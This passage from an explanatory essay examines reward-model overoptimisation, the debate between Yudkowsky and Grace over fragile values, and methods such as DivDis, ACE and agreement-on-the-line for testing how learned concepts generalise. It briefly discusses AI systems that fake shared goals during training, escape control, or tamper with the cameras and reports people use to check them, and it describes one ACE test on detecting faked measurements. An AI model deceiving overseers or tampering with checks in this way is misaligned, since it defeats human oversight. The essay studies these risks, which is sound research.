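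All three studies measured quality with another reward model, because collecting human judgments on so many answers would be very expensive. An error shared by that model and the one being optimised would go unnoticed, as partly happened when Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge trained on the same preferences. So if measured quality never falls, that is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that actual quality didn't fall either.

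### The dispute about fragile values

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. His best-known example is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, and so feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such omission would remove almost all of the future's value, though not that every omission would.

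Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, disputed this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepts that leaving out a whole component of value could be disastrous but doubts that trained networks make errors of that kind. She argues that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. But networks trained on photographs almost never leave out noses, and they capture details of faces that nobody could put into words.

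Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. If an AI system's values fell within the human range, a future shaped by them need not be worse than one shaped by another person's. The reward models that favour "Love" and "Freedom" seem to differ in this mild way, since many people would give either answer. Grace therefore thinks one has to show that a system's values will be too wrong, not just slightly wrong, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

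She makes an exception for a system that pretends to share people's goals during training, because its real goals could be almost anything. She also doesn't consider the overall danger small. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 podcast interview, she said her last rough calculation had given a 19% chance of the world being destroyed.

### The most face-like image

Critics answered that a system pursuing a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest, so the right test is to find the image that a face detector scores as most face-like, rather than to produce a realistic face. When researchers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score, the result is often bizarre, like the meaningless patterns that Golan and colleagues' networks labelled as digits with high confidence.

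Grace told the podcast Hear This Idea that she was unsure why this mattered, because if the highest-scoring image looks wrong and another looks right, people will use the one that looks right. She agreed that it would be concerning if a system escaped human control and then began to maximise.

Others who defended the comparison pointed out that face generators learn how photographs of faces vary and then produce a typical example, rather than searching for the highest score. Even the most probable setting of a generator's random inputs gives an ordinary face. A system could similarly plan by generating the kinds of plan that sensible people make. Having a concept also doesn't require maximising it. People who want friends don't normally search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense that someone is a friend.

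The critics replied, reasonably, that typical results are sometimes not enough. Someone who wants an essay better than any yet written, or a cure that no scientist has found, can't get it by sampling typical human work. The system has to search for something unusual and rely on a learned score to recognise it. People can also spot a badly generated face at a glance, but they may not recognise a bad plan, particularly one that tampers with the cameras or reports they would use to check it. And a one-in-a-million failure is harmless in a face generator but could be irreversible in a system with great power.

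### Bounded errors and the strength of the search

Both sides can be right about small errors because "small" has two meanings. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) the value a system has learned to assign to it. If the two differ by at most ε for every outcome, then

U(chosen) ≥ U′(chosen) − ε ≥ U′(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε,

where "chosen" is the outcome with the highest learned value and "best" is the one with the highest true value. Even perfect maximisation then loses at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 100, an error of at most 1 point everywhere costs at most 2 points.

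Training usually keeps only the average error small. Suppose the learned values are exactly right except for one outcome in a million, which is worthless but gets the highest score, 200. The average error is only 0.0002 points, yet a perfect maximiser would choose the worthless outcome. Yudkowsky's example of a concept of value without boredom could work like this. Everyday life seldom offers the chance to repeat a perfect moment forever, so such a concept might match human judgments of nearly all ordinary choices. But a network trained on human writing will have read many complaints about repetition, which makes this omission less likely.

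A system need not be either a sampler of typical cases or a perfect maximiser. Christian and colleagues give the formula for what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. In the notation used above, it is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ).

When λ is very large, the model still gives typical answers, and as λ approaches zero, it gives only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose one answer in a million has a flaw that the reward model overrates, and all the other answers have equal scores. The table shows how often the trained model would give the flawed answer.

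| λ | Flaw adds 5 points | Flaw adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Halving λ has the same effect as doubling the size of the error, so the strength of the search and the growth of errors with the score have to be judged together. The share of flawed answers also rises abruptly as λ falls. With the 5-point flaw, a developer who saw no problem at λ = 1 might reasonably try λ = 0.5, but at λ = 0.25 the model would give almost nothing but flawed answers.

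The experiments with reward models offer some support to each side. Moderate optimisation of an imperfect concept clearly improved the answers, which fits Grace's view. Stronger optimisation sometimes made them worse, partly through habits, such as writing lists, that people had not favoured in the training data. But long-winded summaries and too many lists are far from a loss of everything of value, and no experiment has used optimisation as strong as that of the system Yudkowsky imagined.

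How hard future systems will search depends partly on what people want from them. Grace expects some economic pressure against extreme maximisation, because employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's aims in unforeseen ways. Her critics expect people to keep setting harder goals, such as preventing all disease, that familiar methods cannot achieve.

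## Methods for choosing or checking how a concept extends

Developers have good reason to settle how a learned concept applies to unfamiliar cases before a system searches for high scores on it. Their attempts also provide evidence about how far the training data determined the concept. If a method changes how a network sorts unfamiliar cases but not how it sorts central ones, the training data must have been compatible with both ways of sorting. A method that changes nothing doesn't show that the data allowed only one way, because the method may be too weak.

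Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Concept Extrapolation* with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Medical advances then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be walking about the next day, so a police system that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

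Franklin and colleagues describe cases where the features that a concept bundled together no longer occur together, so the label no longer clearly applies. They call this model splintering, a term that one of them, Stuart Armstrong, had used since 2020. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For example, people mostly moved to a definition of death based on the brain.

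This leaves open which part of the meaning to keep, and a network can't learn that from cases where all the features occur together. Franklin and colleagues also hold that only mathematical concepts never splinter, but the history of "polyhedron" suggests that even those can.

### Learning two rules from the same labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, a method that finds several ways of extending a concept and then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. In their example, the labelled photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, so a network could fit them by recognising either the animal or the background.

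DivDis gives one network several output layers, called heads, which share all the layers below them. Training minimises

Σᵢ E(i) + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(i, j) + λ₂ × Σᵢ R(i).

E(i) is the error of head i on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit them. The other two terms use unlabelled examples from the new setting. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R(i) grows as head i's overall mix of answers moves away from the mix the researcher expects, which penalises giving the same answer to every example. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

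For two heads, the mutual information in bits is

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples on which one head answers a and the other answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately.

Suppose every labelled plant is either tall and woody, with the label "tree", or short and soft, with the label "not a tree". The unlabelled plants come from the garden centre, where all four combinations of height and woodiness are equally common. Head A classifies plants by height. The table shows the penalty for three ways head B might classify the unlabelled plants.

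| Rule used by head B | Plants on which A and B agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 100% | 1 bit |
| Height, with the answers reversed | 0% | 1 bit |
| Woodiness | 50% | 0 bits |

A penalty on agreement alone would favour the middle row, where head B still uses only height, whereas mutual information favours the last row, where the heads use different features.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the few at the top. The method then keeps the head that gets the most of these right. In the garden centre example, labelling one tall plastic palm would be enough. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though one was enough in one of their image tasks.

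One of the harder tests of DivDis used photographs of birds. The labelled photographs showed waterbirds only against water and land birds only against land, while the new photographs contained all four combinations. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the combination where it did worst. A pair of networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8% on its worst combination, and using the same selection step to choose between them raised this to 36.0%. The selection step helped so little because both ordinary networks had evidently relied on the background.

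These two networks agreed even though another rule also fitted the data, just as the CoinRun agents all ran past the coin. DivDis can find such an alternative rule, but it trains its heads to disagree, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much ordinary networks would differ.

### Choosing how much disagreement to ask for

The garden centre suited DivDis because height and woodiness were unrelated there. Suppose instead that the height and woodiness rules disagree on only 10% of the unlabelled plants. They then share 0.53 bits of information, and DivDis penalises this overlap, which pushes the heads to disagree about plants on which the two sensible rules agree.

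In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found this weakness in DivDis and in a related method that directly rewards opposite answers, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). DivDis worked best when the two rules conflicted on half of the unlabelled examples, and the other method worked best when they conflicted on all of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates of conflict.

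Using the second-best architecture and pre-training instead of the best also lowered performance by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, Benoit and colleagues could make one architecture find the intended rule while another did no better than guessing, or reverse which one succeeded. Learning more than two rules did not help in practice. As they point out, the selection step can't recover a rule that no head has learned. For example, if people cared about whether a plant was alive, a head that had learned height and a head that had learned woodiness would both be wrong.

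Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried to avoid the fixed level of disagreement. In their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the researcher states the smallest share of unlabelled examples on which the rules are likely to conflict. With 1,000 plants and a minimum of 10%, ACE looks for the 50 plants that come closest to getting "tree" from head A and "not a tree" from head B, and the 50 that come closest to the reverse. It trains the heads to give these opposite answers more confidently, without training them to agree or disagree on the other 900. Then it repeats the search with the updated heads.

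Across six collections of images and text, ACE with a 10% minimum did best when the rules conflicted on 10% of examples, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a 50% minimum, it beat the other methods when the rules conflicted on at least 50% of examples, but did poorly when they conflicted on fewer. So the researcher still needs to know roughly how often the rules conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out data, but they set the threshold for "sharply" partly using the true answers. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

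One test of ACE resembles the problem of a system tampering with the measurements people use to check it. The labelled examples contained only trustworthy measurements, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fitted them equally well. ACE had to separate real successes from faked ones in new examples. It came within one percentage point of the best existing method's AUROC on one task and beat the simpler methods on another. Unlike ACE, the best existing method used the fact that each example had several measurements.

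The result in *CoinRun* came from an earlier version of ACE. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward. ACE compared images from these levels with images from training and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go right". A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with about 59% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, reached 65.42%.

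The agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed against the right-hand wall, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages alone. But the evidence comes from one game, and the people who ran the test had developed the method, which the paper describes as proprietary. They didn't compare their agent with one that received real rewards in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the missed coins were just difficult to reach. Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, partly funded the 2025 paper. That paper describes the method as "patent pending" but publishes the formula for a version that classifies images and text, so other researchers can test that version.

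### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A developer who can't choose how a concept extends may still want to know how well the network handles a new setting. Labelling examples from that setting can be expensive, but comparing two networks' answers requires no labels. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks on the same data with different random seeds. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of new photographs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, but in practice they disagreed on close to 10%. When only the starting weights or the order of the examples differed, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

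The explanation relies on calibration, the property that Jordan also drew on. Take all the photographs that a share q of training runs would label "cat" and the rest would label "dog". Two random runs disagree about such a photograph with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are calibrated as a group, a share q of these photographs really are cats. A random run then mislabels a cat with probability 1 − q and a dog with probability q, so its error rate is

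q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

the same as the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues proved the general version, but they did not prove that networks will be calibrated on any particular kind of input. When they moved pre-trained networks between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the rule held approximately except from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

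Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that also covers networks with different architectures. They compared hundreds of networks across more than 20 changes of data. Where accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data followed a straight line, agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

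Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion to a bell curve that Mukherjee and colleagues used for misbehaviour on different topics. A developer can measure agreement without labels for the new data, work out a and b, and use them to predict accuracy. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and a constant of −0.239. With these values, a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs is predicted to be right about 88% of the time in fog. The line fitted to actual accuracy gives 87%.

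Where the pattern held, the predictions were off by at most about 2% on average. The pattern failed on images of cancer tissue and on pictures from wildlife cameras. Agreement also didn't follow a clear line in those two cases, so a developer would have had some warning. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier, and Baek and colleagues could not fully explain why.

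These methods estimate an average over a whole collection, so they reveal little about rare cases such as plastic trees. Similarity scores for whole layers have the same limitation.

### When copies share their mistakes

Agreement is useful only if networks make different mistakes, and copies of one pre-trained model often make mistakes that are too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests the method on large pre-trained models after light fine-tuning. The researchers made sets of copies that differed in only one respect, then used each set to predict accuracy on new data. The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the true score.

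| What differed between copies | Corrupted photographs | Questions on Amazon text | Questions on Reddit text | New sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Selection of training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

In the last two rows, the copies kept agreeing on the new data even as their accuracy fell, so their agreement overstated their accuracy. Random starting weights for the output layer made the copies differ enough for the method to work, though its estimates for corrupted photographs were still rather poor.

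Agreement among networks is an even less reliable check when they all extend a pattern in the same wrong way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a group of networks to compute 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point, and then tested them at distances outside the training range. The networks' error was 2.42, but the disagreement among them was only 9% of that. Outside their training data, networks of this type continue in a straight line, and these all continued in the same direction, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

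In a related experiment, six networks learned sin(x² + y²), whose values always lie between −1 and 1. Beyond the training range, their error was more than 4, but their disagreement with one another was only about a quarter of that. A program that searched for a formula instead found the exact one from the same data. Rocha and colleagues conclude that only a system that commits to an exact rule can reliably identify where it is competent. The program succeeded because people had included the sine function among its building blocks. Without it, the program returned a wrong formula, although the formula's poor fit to the training data made the error detectable. Nobody has a comparable list of building blocks for concepts such as "tree" or "harmful".

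These mistakes can also occur without extreme numbers. In the bird experiment, the two ordinary networks both relied on the background, so comparing their answers would probably have given little warning. Eaton and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which two learners each combine many randomly drawn models. Almost all of these models are useless, and a very rare one is perfect. Until the learners draw the rare one, their predictions are poor but largely agree.

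Starting from the same pre-trained model seems to be an important reason that language models share errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also compares models fine-tuned from different starting points, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Agreement among these models tracked accuracy on unfamiliar questions and sentence pairs, which means their errors differed enough for agreement to be informative. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared fewer errors when they came from separate pre-training runs.

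Assuming the same of current chatbots would be risky, because the models in these experiments are much older and weaker, and Parikh's census shows how similar the answers of newer models from different developers can be. But naming an oak isn't a mistake, so the census can't show how often the models make the same mistake. Measuring that requires questions with known answers that each model sometimes gets wrong. Researchers could then compare how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often they would if their errors were independent.

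### Who decides the disputed cases

DivDis needs a person to label a few examples, and the more successful ACE agent needed a person to choose between two pictures. The methods based on agreement need no labels from the new setting, but they only estimate how often a network will be wrong. They can't determine which of two extensions people want, and they assume that each case has a correct label.

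That assumption was safe in the tests of DivDis and ACE because the cases were novel but not borderline. A waterbird photographed on land is still a waterbird, and the coin is worth the same wherever it is, so any competent person would have chosen the same rule.

With "tree", the examples on which two heads disagree most could include petrified trunks and plastic Christmas trees, which people also disagree about. DivDis would therefore select the examples that people label least consistently. Suppose two heads give opposite answers to all 16 selected examples and the people labelling them are evenly split. Each head then matches eight labels, and the choice between them is arbitrary. If one person supplies all 16 labels, DivDis will pick a clear winner, but the network will have learned that person's concept. The selection step cannot distinguish this from a choice that everyone would have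 made.

A developer could instead collect several people's labels for each example and keep both heads when the labels conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of heads to measure uncertainty, which would let a system refer a case to a person when their outputs differ. Another option is to average the two goals, as the ACE agent did, but that agent had an easy compromise because it could often collect the coin and then continue to the right. A system that must either answer or refuse a request has no such compromise when one rule classifies the request as harmful and another classifies it as harmless.

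People settle some disputes about how a concept extends by giving an institution the authority to decide. Franklin and colleagues note that much of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. A developer could use such a decision to label the disputed examples, but neither DivDis nor ACE provides a way to reach one.
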